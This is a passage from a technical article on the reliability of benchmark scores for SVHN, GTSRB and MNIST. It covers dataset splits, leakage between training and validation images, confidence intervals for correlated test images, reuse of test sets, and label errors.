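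2. For each set, compute the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the activations spread and which ones rise and fall together.
3. Treat each set as a bell-shaped cloud with that mean and covariance, and compute the distance between the clouds: FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The first term grows as the two clouds get farther apart, and the second grows as they differ more in size or shape. Two random samples from the same pool never match exactly, so a distance means little without a baseline. Xiao and colleagues therefore drew two non-overlapping samples of 10,000 images from the training set and one of 10,000 from the test set, and repeated this five times. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

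| Average FID between | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN after re-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| two training samples | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| a training and a test sample | 16.7 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

For CIFAR-10, the distance is the same whether the second sample comes from the training or the test set. For SVHN, it is five times as large when the second sample comes from the test set. The last column shows SVHN-Remix, which Xiao and colleagues made by pooling the two sets, shuffling them and dividing them again, keeping each set's size and digit counts. The gap disappears, so it came from the official split and not from house numbers in general.

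FID shows that the sets differ but not how. Evidence of how they differ comes from generative models, which learn how probable different images are and can produce new ones. Researchers score many of these models by likelihood, the probability that a trained model assigns to the test images. They often express it as bits per dimension, the number of bits the model would need to store each colour value, so lower is better. A model should do slightly worse on test images than on its training images. But on SVHN, Xiao and colleagues found that the test images needed far fewer bits than the training images for a diffusion model and for one of two variational autoencoders (both common types of generative model). The other autoencoder also did better on the test images at first, until it began to memorise the training set. On SVHN-Remix, the models did better on the training images, as expected.

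Their explanation is that the test images lie inside the range that the training images cover but are concentrated in the part that is easy to model. The shorter house numbers may contribute, since crops from them contain fewer neighbouring digits, but that is a guess. The effect is a serious problem for anyone developing generative models, because the usual sign of memorising is a test score that falls behind the training score, and on the official split a model can memorise a good deal before that happens.

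### Why accuracy could not reveal it

A generative model has to learn how common each kind of image is, while a classifier only has to learn which label goes with a given image. Suppose half of the training crops are plain and half are busy, but 80 percent of the test crops are plain. A classifier that gets 96 percent of each kind right scores 96 percent on either mixture, though its accuracy would change with the mixture if it were better at one kind than the other. A generative model that needs 1.5 bits for plain crops and 2.5 for busy ones averages 2.0 on the training mixture and 1.7 on the test mixture.

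The official test score would not reveal a mismatch between SVHN's training and test images, because nobody knows what the score would have been without one. Classifiers nearly always do better on training images than on test images, and a mismatch would only make that gap somewhat wider or narrower. Measuring the effect requires splitting the data again and retraining. Xiao and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and got similar loss curves on the original and new splits, even though loss, the quantity that training reduces, is more sensitive than accuracy. They also computed the Inception Score, which rates a set of images by how confidently a classifier labels them and how varied the labels are. It was 8.5 for training images and 8.1 for test images, a difference within the spread between runs. Like accuracy, the Inception Score depends on a classifier's outputs,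 which is why it also failed to reveal the mismatch.

This is reassuring about SVHN as a test of classifiers, but loss curves that look alike for one small network could still hide a difference of a tenth or two of a percentage point, which is about how far apart the best classifiers now are. Smooth, blurred crops take few bits to store, but blur was one of the main reasons the human readers made mistakes, so a small compressed size doesn't show that the test images are easy or that SVHN's accuracies are inflated.

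Xiao and colleagues recommend SVHN-Remix for every use except classification. Their advice doesn't clearly cover software testing, because the networks under test are classifiers but surprise adequacy, like FID, depends on the distance between test and training images. On the official split, surprise adequacy scores could partly reflect how the makers divided the images.

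## How GTSRB was made and why its test images are not independent

Xiao and colleagues repaired SVHN's uneven split by pooling the images and dividing them again at random. Doing the same to GTSRB would make its test unreliable. GTSRB's images come from video, and each road sign appears in 30 pictures from the same few seconds, so a random division would put some pictures of a sign in the training set and others in the test set. The official split avoids this and is sounder than SVHN's, but its 12,630 test images show only about 421 different signs.

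### From ten hours of video to 51,840 images

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues recorded about 10 hours of daytime video while driving on various types of German road in March, October and November 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). They used one camera, which took 25 frames a second and set its own exposure. They marked and labelled the signs in the frames using annotation software, and so obtained 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. Their first paper, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011), gives about 133,000 images for the same number of signs. They call the images of one sign, taken as the car approaches and passes it, a "track".

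Tracks had anything from about 5 to 250 images, depending on the car's speed and the traffic. At 25 frames a second, 5 images cover a fifth of a second and 250 cover ten seconds of slow traffic. Stallkamp and colleagues cut the collection down with three rules:

1. Discard every track with fewer than 30 images.
2. Discard every class with fewer than 9 tracks.
3. From each remaining track, keep 30 images at even intervals.

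Without the last rule, the dataset would have contained many near-identical pictures of signs that cars pass slowly, such as stop signs and low speed limits. Stallkamp and colleagues kept 30 images of each sign rather than one because a sign's appearance changes as the car approaches. It is small and coarse from a distance and often blurred close up, and the light and viewing angle also change.

The rules left 51,840 images in 43 classes. With 30 images per sign, that makes 1,728 signs, so the makers dropped 688 signs and 27 classes. The public files contain 51,839 images, according to *Improved Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Algorithm for Intelligent Vehicles*. The missing image must belong to a training track, because the 39,209 training images are one short of a multiple of 30, while the 12,630 test images are an exact multiple.

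The 30 images are still very alike. The 2,416 original signs had 60 frames each on average, so a typical track lasted 2.4 seconds and its 30 remaining images are 0.08 seconds apart. A car at 50 km/h moves about a metre in 0.08 seconds.

### The official split

Stallkamp and colleagues divided the tracks at random within each class, with half going to a basic training set, a quarter to a validation set and a quarter to the test set. All the images of a track stayed in the same set. The validation set was the test set for the first round of a competition and later joined the training data, bringing the training set to 39,209 images. According to GTSRB's *Dataset* page, each real-world sign occurs only once in the data, so a classifier can't gain accuracy by recognising a particular sign from training by its dents or background. MNIST's makers kept each writer's digits on one side of the split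 for the same reason.

The 12,630 test images show 421 signs, and the training images show 1,307. The makers shuffled the test images and removed the track information so that nobody could use one picture of a sign to work out the label of another.

Splitting by track doesn't remove every connection between the training and test sets. Motorways often have the same speed limit sign on both sides of the road. The car passes both signs at the same moment in the same light, but they produce separate tracks, so one may be in the training set and the other in the test set. Stallkamp and colleagues don't report how many such pairs there are.

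The smallest classes have very few signs. *A lightweight network architecture for traffic sign recognition* (An, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives class sizes of 210 to 2,250 images, which in the training set means 7 to 75 signs. A class with 7 training signs had 9 in total, the minimum the makers allowed, so its test images show 2 signs. A classifier that never recognised this class would get 60 test images wrong and could still score 99.5 percent overall, slightly more than the winner of the 2011 competition.

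### How a random validation split leaks

Most researchers who train on GTSRB hold out part of the 39,209 training images for validation, and many software libraries pick these images at random. With a random 20 percent held out, each validation image has on average 23 of the other 29 pictures of the same sign in the training set. The chance that both of its neighbours in the video are missing from the training set is only 4 percent. A network can then get the validation image right by remembering an almost identical one, which makes the validation score too high and may lead the researcher to train for too long or choose too large a network.

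An and colleagues split the training folder 8:2 into 31,433 images for training and 7,776 for validation. Every track has 30 images except one with 29, and no set of whole tracks adds up to 7,776, so at least one track must have images in both parts. This leak did not directly inflate their final accuracy of 97.53 percent, which comes from the official test set, but any settings they chose using the validation images had a poor basis.

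A hint of the effect appears in *Co-domain Embedding using Deep Quadruplet Networks for Unseen Traffic Sign Recognition* by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018). They trained a network on 22 of the 43 classes and classified each image by the official sign drawing that the network placed closest to it. They drew their validation images at random from the training set.

| Accuracy | Validation images | Official test images |
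|---|---|---|
| 22 classes used in training | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 21 classes not used in training | 41.6% | 45.2% |

Accuracy fell between validation and test only for the classes the network had trained on, even though it had more training images for the test. Leakage would produce this pattern, because the network could have memorised signs only from those classes. But Kim and colleagues don't state whether they sampled single images or whole tracks, so the cause could be something else.

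Leaked images also inflate scores on other kinds of images. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), adding 10 to 20 percent of leaked images to a clean split of driving scenes raised an object detector's scores by more than 12 percent. Adding more to a split that already had some never raised them by more than 5 percent, so a small leak causes most of the inflation. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) reports results for a detector trained on photographs of wheat fields. With a random split, it scored 80.0 on validation images and 61.5 on the test set. With a split that kept related images together, it scored 70.0 and 62.5. The test scores were about the same, but the random split gave a much higher validation score. The 7.5-point gap that remained between validation and test scores when related images were kept together probably reflects real differences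 between the training fields and the test fields.

Leakage must inflate a strong network's score less on GTSRB, since a network that scores 99.5 percent on the test set can gain at most half a point. But half a point is about the difference between the 2011 winner's score and today's best. Leakage is also harder to notice on GTSRB. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) criticises a random split of video frames and treats accuracy near 100 percent on both the training and the test images as a warning sign, but a good network can reach that accuracy on GTSRB with a split without leakage.

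Researchers can easily avoid the leak by using the validation set that the makers still supply, which shares no signs with the basic training set. Those who prefer another split can use the file names to group the images by track. *signs dictionary*, a guide to the data for students, explains that each file name begins with the track number. The numbering starts again in each class, so it takes both the class and the track number to identify a sign.

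Careful splits were not standard when GTSRB came out. Stallkamp and colleagues give the example of Maldonado Bascón and colleagues, who reported 95.5 percent accuracy in 2010 on about 36,000 images of Spanish signs. That study split the images at random, preserving only the class proportions, so pictures of the same sign may have been in both the training and test sets. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) later applied GTSRB's rule to 200 categories of Slovenian signs, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recommends it for film of railway signals, where one sequence can have 5,200 images.

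### The 2011 competition

GTSRB began as a competition for the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. More than 20 teams took part in an online round in January 2011. Submissions were unlimited at first, and a few teams sent in many versions of the same method to find the settings that did best on the test images. The organisers then set a limit of ten per team, and they wrote in their 2011 paper that three to five would have been better. They published the labels of that test set and held the final in August on images that no team had seen. Each team had one submission and about 80 minutes to run its classifier. Scores from the final are better evidence than most later ones, because the organisers released the final test set and its labels three weeks afterwards.

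The winner was a committee of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. Judging by their training times, there were about 25 networks. The committee scored 99.46 percent, compared with 99.22 percent for the best human and 98.84 percent for the average human. The two human figures come from different experiments.

To measure average human accuracy, Stallkamp and colleagues had 32 people label about 400 randomly chosen test images each, with only one person labelling each image. The screen showed the image at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast, and the person clicked on one of the 43 classes. Some people did better than others, but because they labelled different images, the researchers couldn't tell whether those people were more skilled or had easier images.

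To measure the best human score, eight volunteers labelled the same 500 validation images, and the highest scorer then labelled all 12,630 test images over several sessions. The result shows little about how well a person could do with practice. A sample of 500 is also small for choosing between people who are all about 99 percent accurate, because each score has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points even if the images are independent.

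### Errors by sign group

Stallkamp and colleagues give accuracies for six groups of signs. Multiplied by the number of test images in each group, they give the number of wrong images:

| Group | Test signs | Committee | Best person | 32 people | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 139 | 22 | 70 | 99 | 58 |
| Other prohibitions | 50 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| End of a restriction | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
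| Mandatory (blue) | 59 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Danger (triangles) | 93 | 26 | 22 | 37 | 55 |
| Unique signs | 68 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| All | 421 | 68 | 98 | 146 | 213 |

The single network, which came third in the final behind the average human, was a convolutional network by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun.

The committee classified 30 more images correctly than the best person did, and GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign. Stallkamp and colleagues found the difference statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test treated the images as independent, which overstates the evidence.

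The committee's whole lead over the best person comes from speed limit signs. On all the other groups together, the committee got 46 images wrong and the best person 28. People mostly failed on small images in which they couldn't make out the digits. The best person made no errors on signs larger than 45 pixels, while the committee did slightly worse on very large images than on medium ones, possibly because of motion blur. A driver who can't read a distant sign will usually see it larger a second later, but the experiment showed single images out of order. The 2011 result suggests that the committee was better at reading small, blurred numbers.

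Between 11 and 15 of the committee's 68 errors came from one sign, a yellow diamond that gives the driver the right of way. The committee got about half of the sign's 30 images wrong, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly disappeared. Without this sign, it would have made at most 5 errors in the group of unique signs. People had no trouble with it because no other sign in the dataset has that shape. The test set contains 421 signs, and this one happened to be in bad light. The committee would probably have scored about 99.55 percent if the makers' random draw had put this sign in the training set, and closer to 99.35 percent if the draw had put a second one like it in the test set.

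Most other confusions were between signs in the same group. Classifiers and people mistook one speed limit for another, or mixed up triangular signs whose symbols look similar when blurred, such as the winding road and the leaping deer. Accuracy treats reading a 30 as an 80 the same as reading a 70 as an 80. As with SVHN's digits, the most common classes also affect accuracy the most. A third of the test images show speed limits, while the group for the end of a restriction has only 12 signs. The single network scored 94.4 percent on that group by getting 20 images wrong, which is fewer images than one track contains.

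### What the selection leaves out

A classifier's score on GTSRB says nothing direct about the following:

- Driving at night. All the video is from daytime. At night, signs reflect the car's own headlights, and even the computer-generated signs of Sielemann and colleagues, which include night scenes, don't simulate that reflection.
- Most of the year. There is no video from summer, when leaves hide more signs, or from December to February.
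- Rare and new signs. The makers dropped 27 of the 70 classes they had found because there were too few examples. Germany also introduced new signs in 2020, ten years after the recordings.
- Signs that the car saw only briefly. If the makers labelled every frame, a track of under 30 images means less than 1.2 seconds in view. A car at 130 km/h covers 43 metres in that time and a car at 50 km/h only 17, so the rule probably removed more signs from fast roads, as well as signs that a lorry hid for part of the time.
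- Other countries. When Kim and colleagues took networks trained on GTSRB and matched Chinese signs to their official drawings, accuracy was between 34 and 42 percent. The networks had seen no Chinese signs in training, so a low score was to be expected.

The largest omission is probably the step of finding the sign. A car's camera records a whole street, and a program has to locate any signs in it before a classifier can name them. GTSRB's makers did this step themselves by marking a box around each sign, and the test files include the box's position. The winning committee used it to cut away the margin around the sign. Two of its errors came from boxes that were slightly off centre, which suggests that less careful boxes from a program might cause more errors. GTSRB also has no pictures without a sign, so it can't show how a classifier would react if the program mistook a round advertisement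 for one.

*The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* (2013) treats finding signs as a separate problem from classifying them, and provides 900 street images with up to six signs each. Overall performance depends on both steps. If a detector finds 95 percent of the signs and the classifier names 99.9 percent of those correctly, the system still misses or misreads about 5 percent, and improving the classifier would hardly help.

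In one respect, classifying a GTSRB image is harder than recognizing a sign while driving, because a car can photograph a sign many times and combine the classifier's answers. A vote over 30 frames would give the right answer if the classifier got only two or three of them wrong. It would help much less with the overexposed diamond, where about half of the answers were wrong for the same reason.

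Sielemann and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act, in the version adopted in March 2024, requires test data to be representative and as complete as possible for a system's intended purpose. The Act classes safety components for road traffic as high-risk. By that standard, GTSRB's test set would be hard to defend for a car that also drives at night, on motorways or outside Germany, whatever a classifier scores on it.

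## What a score close to 100 percent can and cannot distinguish

Every test score depends partly on chance. One overexposed sign lowered the 2011 GTSRB winner's score by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the scores of the best MNIST classifiers now differ by only a few images. To know whether such a small gap is meaningful, a researcher has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

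### The margin around an error rate

The usual confidence interval for an error rate is

ν ± z √(ν(1 − ν)/n)

where ν is the error rate on the test set, n is the number of test images and z is the number of standard deviations to allow on each side, about 2 for 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent describes the procedure. If someone drew many test sets from the same pool and computed an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the classifier's error rate on the whole pool.

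An error rate of 1 percent on MNIST's 10,000 test images has a margin of ± 0.2 points, which means 100 ± 20 wrong images. For the record SVHN error rate, 0.99 percent on 26,032 images, the margin is ± 0.12 points. The SVHN margin should be slightly wider than that, because groups of its digits come from the same picture.

The formula works badly when a classifier makes very few errors, for two reasons. It assumes that the number of errors varies symmetrically around its average, like a bell curve, but a count that averages 3 can't fall below 0 and can reach 8. It also computes the spread from the observed error rate, so a classifier that makes few errors by luck also gets a narrow interval. For example, a classifier with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 will get all 10,000 test images right about 37 percent of the time. The formula then gives 0 ± 0, which excludes the true rate, so the "95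 percent" interval contains the true rate at most 63 percent of the time.

A safer choice is the exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, mention as the kind of method that guarantees the stated confidence. For a classifier with 9 errors it works like this:

1. Find the error rate so low that 9 or more errors would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. This is the lower end of the interval.
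2. Find the error rate so high that 9 or fewer errors would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. This is the upper end.

On 10,000 test images, the two methods give these ranges, in errors per 10,000:

| Observed errors | Usual formula | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 to 120 | 81 to 122 |
| 9 | 3 to 15 | 4 to 17 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 6.5 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |

The normal approximation and the exact method give nearly the same confidence interval at 100 errors, but at 0 errors the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width. For the MNIST record of 99.91 percent, the exact 95 percent interval runs from 99.83 to 99.96 percent.

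Hong and colleagues also give a formula for the number of test images needed to confirm a given improvement. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 99.91 percent, and its makers want an 80 percent chance of showing, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that it is above 99.87 percent. They would need about 35,000 independent images, but MNIST's official test set has 10,000.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same images

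Two classifiers tested on the same images can differ reliably even if their confidence intervals overlap. Most of the chance variation in a test score comes from which images are in the test set, and those are the same for both classifiers. Images that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better, so a paired comparison counts only the images that exactly one of them gets wrong.

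Let n₁₂ be the number of images that only the first classifier gets wrong, and n₂₁ the number that only the second gets wrong. Yadav and Bottou count the first classifier as worse, with 95 percent confidence, when

n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

If the classifiers were equally good, each image in dispute would be like a coin toss, and the square root is the standard deviation of the difference between heads and tails. (The multiplier is 1.7 instead of 2 because the question is only whether the first is worse, not whether they differ in either direction.)

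In one example, the first classifier gets 200 of 10,000 images wrong and the second gets 170 wrong. Their separate intervals, about 200 ± 28 and 170 ± 26, overlap, so they don't settle which classifier is better. But both classifiers are wrong on 160 of the same images, which leaves 40 that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second gets wrong. The difference of 30 is 4.2 times √50, far above the threshold of 1.7. A fair coin would land heads at least 40 times in 50 tosses only about once in 84,000 sets of tosses.

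A researcher who makes many comparisons will find some large differences by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error by the number of comparisons. Yadav and Bottou calculate that the difference in their example would remain statistically significant as one of up to 4,545 comparisons. (An exact coin-toss calculation, instead of the bell-curve approximation, gives about 4,200.) The interval around a single score becomes too wide much sooner. After only 50 experiments, the corrected interval for the 2 percent error rate is ± 0.5 points, which cannot separate it from 1.7 percent.

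Yadav and Bottou add that four extra errors in 10,000 can be enough to call one classifier worse. This requires the better classifier to make no errors that the other avoids, and even then four is slightly too few. If the classifiers were equally accurate, each image that only one of them gets right would be like a coin toss, and four heads in four tosses happen one time in 16, or about 6 percent. It takes five to get below 5 percent.

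A published MNIST accuracy gives the number of errors but not which images were misclassified, so a reader comparing the top results can only work out the best and worst cases. If a rival misses all 9 of the images that the record holder misses, plus some others, the record is clearly better only if the rival makes at least 14 errors in total. If the two have no errors in common, the rival must make at least 19. A classifier with 13 errors has therefore not been shown to be worse than the record, whatever the overlap.

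A paired test compares two trained networks, so even a clear result doesn't settle which training method is better. Training the same network again from a different random start gives different errors, and a difference of a few images can easily disappear between runs. Comparing methods therefore requires several training runs of each.

### Thirty pictures of one sign

Both the interval and the paired test assume that the test images are independent. But the GTSRB test set contains 30 pictures of each of 421 signs, and a classifier that fails on one picture of a sign will probably fail on other pictures of it.

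Let ρ be the correlation between two pictures of the same sign, in whether the classifier gets them wrong. At ρ = 0 they are independent, and at ρ = 1 the classifier gets either all of a sign's pictures right or all of them wrong. For m pictures that each have variance σ², the variance of the total number of errors is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first term on the left is the variance if the pictures were independent. The second adds a contribution from every pair of pictures. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than the usual formula gives. The margin grows by the square root of the design effect. For GTSRB, m is 30, so even a small ρ has a large effect.

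On the leaderboard in GTSRB's *Results*, the best entry scores 99.71 percent and the 2011 committee scores 99.46. The 0.25-point gap is about 32 images, roughly the number of pictures of a single sign. The table shows the 95 percent margin around the committee's score for several assumed values of ρ.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent images | Margin in points | Margin in images |
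|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12,630 | ± 0.13 | ± 16 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 5,155 | ± 0.20 | ± 26 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 3,238 | ± 0.26 | ± 32 |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 1,302 | ± 0.41 | ± 51 |
| 1 | 30 | 421 | ± 0.71 | ± 90 |

From about ρ = 0.1, the margin is larger than the gap. (At ρ = 1 it is also larger than the committee's 68 errors, so the bell-curve formula no longer makes sense there.)

The published errors suggest which row is realistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is about tests of language models, gives a formula for grouped test questions that needs no assumed ρ. For GTSRB, this means subtracting the average number of errors per sign from each sign's count, squaring the differences and adding them up. The committee averaged 0.16 errors per sign and made between 11 and 15 of its 68 errors on one yellow diamond. If it made 15 there, the diamond alone adds about 220 to the sum, and the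 total is about 267 even if every other error was on a different sign. Independent images would give about 68, so the design effect is 3.9, which corresponds to ρ = 0.10. If the committee made 11 errors on the diamond, ρ is 0.05. Any other sign with several errors would raise the estimate. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on one sign, but it makes ρ = 0 hard to defend.

A paired comparison is fairer to the better of the two leaderboard entries, which has about 37 errors to the committee's 68. The result depends on how many errors they share, which the leaderboard doesn't show. If they share none, the difference is 3.0 standard deviations assuming independent images, and a correlation ρ of about 0.05 in the difference between the two classifiers is enough to make it insignificant. If the committee also missed all 37, the difference is 5.6 standard deviations under the same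 assumption and stays significant up to a ρ of about 0.24. This ρ need not equal the correlation in either classifier's errors. The newer network is probably better, but the test set gives much less evidence for it than 12,630 images would suggest.

The same problem affects the p-value of 0.014 that Stallkamp and colleagues computed with McNemar's paired test for the committee's lead over the best human. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two were equally good. The test treats each disputed image as a separate coin toss. When images come in groups of 30, one difficult sign can affect many tosses at once, so large differences happen by luck more often than the test assumes and the p-value comes out too small. A ρ of only 0.02 would raise this one to 0.05, and a ρ of 0.1 would raise it to about 0.2. The evidence that the committee beat the best person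 at reading traffic signs is therefore weak. Its lead over the best single network, 68 errors to 213, is much better supported. Stallkamp and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for that lead, which would stay under 0.05 up to a ρ of about 0.34.

Hong and colleagues tested the usual 95 percent interval on simulated data with 50 to 200 groups of 100 to 300 observations each and a correlation of 0.8 within groups. When all the observations in a group were equally correlated, the usual intervals often contained the true value only 20 to 40 percent of the time. When the correlation faded with distance, as it might along a video, they contained the true value much more often, but in most cases still less than 95 percent of the time. Intervals that allowed for the groups contained the true value 91 to 96 percent of the time.

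Hong and colleagues also tried this on real data, recordings from the phones of 30 people who were walking, sitting or lying down. A classifier scored 0.774 on 25 of these people, and they tested whether that was really above a target of 0.755. The test gave p < 0.001 when it treated every recording as independent, but p = 0.181 when it accounted for the recordings coming from only 25 people.

For GTSRB, a researcher could apply such a method by resampling whole signs instead of single images, a technique called the cluster bootstrap. But the makers removed the track information from the test set, so the researcher would have to work out which images show the same sign.

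### Reusing the same test set

If many groups tune classifiers against the same MNIST test digits and publish only their best versions, the top scores are partly due to luck. Suppose 100 groups each trained a network with a true error rate of 14 in 10,000, and their error counts were independent. The best network would typically make about 6 errors on the 10,000 test digits and look like a new record. Real networks tend to misclassify the same few digits, so their error counts are much less independent and the effect is smaller.

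*Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* pointed out in 2007 that MNIST has no separate development set, which leads to "training on the testing data". Its experiments avoided this by fixing all settings on a different dataset of digits from US mail and then running the result once on MNIST.

The 50,000 digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered made it possible to check the damage, because nobody could have tuned on them. They trained classifiers on the MNIST training set and tested them on both sets:

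| Classifier | Error on official 10,000 | Error on recovered 50,000 | Rank on official | Rank on recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% | 1 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 2 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 3 | 2 |
| Convolutional network C | 0.46% | 0.56% | 4 | 4 |
| Convolutional network D | 0.58% | 0.69% | 5 | 5 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 6 | 7 |
| Convolutional network B | 0.86% | 0.97% | 7 | 6 |
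| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 8 | 8 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% | 9 | 9 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 10 | 10 |

Every classifier does worse on the recovered digits. LeNet-5's error rate rises from 0.82 to 1.08 percent, an increase of nearly a third. The ranking hardly changes, with only two swaps, each between classifiers that differ by only 4 errors on the official set.

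Choosing settings on the official test digits also worked well. The best number of neighbours and the best support vector machine settings were the same on the official and recovered digits. For the network with one hidden layer, the best size was 700 units on the official digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but a paired test found no significant difference between sizes from 300 to 1,100. Yadav and Bottou conclude that absolute scores on a reused test set become unreliable, but that comparisons between classifiers stay valid for much longer because the classifiers are tested on the same images.

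Reuse may not have caused the whole gap. The nearest-neighbour method has only one setting to tune, and its error rate still rose by 0.24 points, though that is within its margin of error. The official 10,000 digits may be a slightly easier sample. If the 240 or so employees in the recovered set wrote less neatly than the official set's 48, every classifier would do worse on it, tuned or not. All ten classifiers did worse, but their results are not ten independent pieces of evidence because they were tested on the same two sets. Whatever the cause, an official MNIST score slightly overstates how well a classifier would do on new digits from the same source.

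Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) directly tested the effect of tuning on test data in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a version of MNIST that turns the digits into short one-dimensional signals. In each run, they trained 30 copies of a network with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, then picked the best copy once by its validation score and once by its test score.

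Picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, where the networks scored between 54 and 65 percent, and by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, where they scored 92 to 95 percent. On both benchmarks the gain was roughly half of the normal variation between runs. Across all five benchmarks, the order changed in only 2 of 40 cases when every network was tuned on the test set. When only one network was, it overtook a rival it would otherwise have trailed in 18 of 40 cases. A ranking can therefore stay mostly the same if everyone tunes on the test set, but it becomes unfair if only some researchers do, and readers usually can't tell which MNIST papers did.

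Other evidence suggests that reusing a test set does limited harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) summarises a 2019 study of over 100 contests on the website Kaggle, which found little sign of substantial overfitting. Entrants in these contests see their rank on one test set during the contest, and the organisers decide the result on another. The paper also describes work showing that reuse can do less damage when there are more classes, because a score then reveals less about the correct labels. If this holds for these benchmarks, GTSRB with its 43 classes should be harder to overfit than MNIST with 10.

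The main reason for caution is that these results mostly concern ordinary use with limited feedback. Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which ignores earlier results when choosing the next settings, and they warn that tuning step by step could inflate scores more. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows mathematically that when a benchmark reports several criteria, the test set needed for reliable reuse can grow exponentially with their number. It also reports simple attacks on snapshots of four language-model benchmarks. GTSRB's website gives much richer feedback than a single score. According to Stallkamp and colleagues, it shows participants their results for each group of signs, a table of which classes the classifier confuses, and every misclassified image. Someone who changes the classifier to handle those images is fitting it to the test set, even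 if they mean well.

### Wrong labels

On a saturated test set, images with wrong labels can make up a large share of the remaining errors.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. Checking every image by hand would have cost too much, so they first used a method called confident learning to find suspects:

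1. Train a network on the training set, then fine-tune it on part of the test set and let it predict the rest, rotating the parts. Each test image gets a probability for every class from a network that hasn't seen its label.
2. For each class, average the probability that the network gives that class over the images labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold, so a class that the network finds hard has a lower one.
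3. Count how many images labelled as one class reach the threshold of another. These counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
4. Flag that many images, starting with those where the network most strongly prefers another class to the given label.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at each flagged image next to clear examples of both classes and chose the given label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose it.

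On the MNIST test set, the method flagged 100 images and the workers rejected the labels of 15, or 0.15 percent of the test set. For 10 of the 15, most workers chose the network's predicted label. For 3, most thought neither label fitted, and for 2 there was no majority.

If the workers were right, a perfect reader of digits would disagree with the official label on 10 of the 15 images whose labels they rejected and could only guess at the other 5. It would score between 99.85 and 99.90 percent, which is below the record of 99.91. The record holder made 9 errors, so it must have agreed with at least 6 of the 15 rejected labels, including at least one for which the workers clearly saw a different digit. It may have been lucky, or it may have learned the habits of the people who made the labels. It may also have been right, since five people glancing at a tiny scrawl can make mistakes. In any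 case, a gain from 9 errors to 5 would be poor evidence of better reading.

The count of 15 is probably too low, because the workers saw only flagged images. Northcutt and colleagues had experts check some ImageNet images that the method had not flagged, and about 16 percent of those were also mislabeled. This raised their estimate of ImageNet's label error rate from about 6 percent to nearly 20. MNIST's labels are much cleaner, but if only 1 in 1,000 of its 9,900 unflagged images were mislabeled, that would add about 10 errors to the count.

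Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, checked the same test set with a weighted vote among the original labels, two label-checking programs and four models that process both images and text. They flagged 24 MNIST labels as wrong and 469 images as having a second plausible label, such as a digit they rate 54 percent likely to be a 9 and 46 percent likely to be a 4. The count of 24 is close enough to 15 to be believable. The count of 469 is doubtful, because the voting rule accepts a second label if any two of the four models agree on it, and these models read MNIST digits badly, matching the Mechanical Turk workers' answers on only 37 to 52 percent of the images.

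Wrong labels can also change which classifier looks best. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on ImageNet and found that correcting the labels left the overall ranking almost unchanged but nearly reversed the ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, the large network NASNet was first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They attribute this to larger networks being better at learning patterns in the labelling mistakes. This hardly affects the total score on ImageNet, because ordinary errors far outnumber the mislabelled images. On MNIST, where the leading networks have 9 to 20 errors left and 15 or more labels are doubtful, the order at the top may depend largely on the doubtful images. *Confident Learning* (2019) found wrong labels in MNIST's training set too, so a network could learn the same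 mistakes in training.

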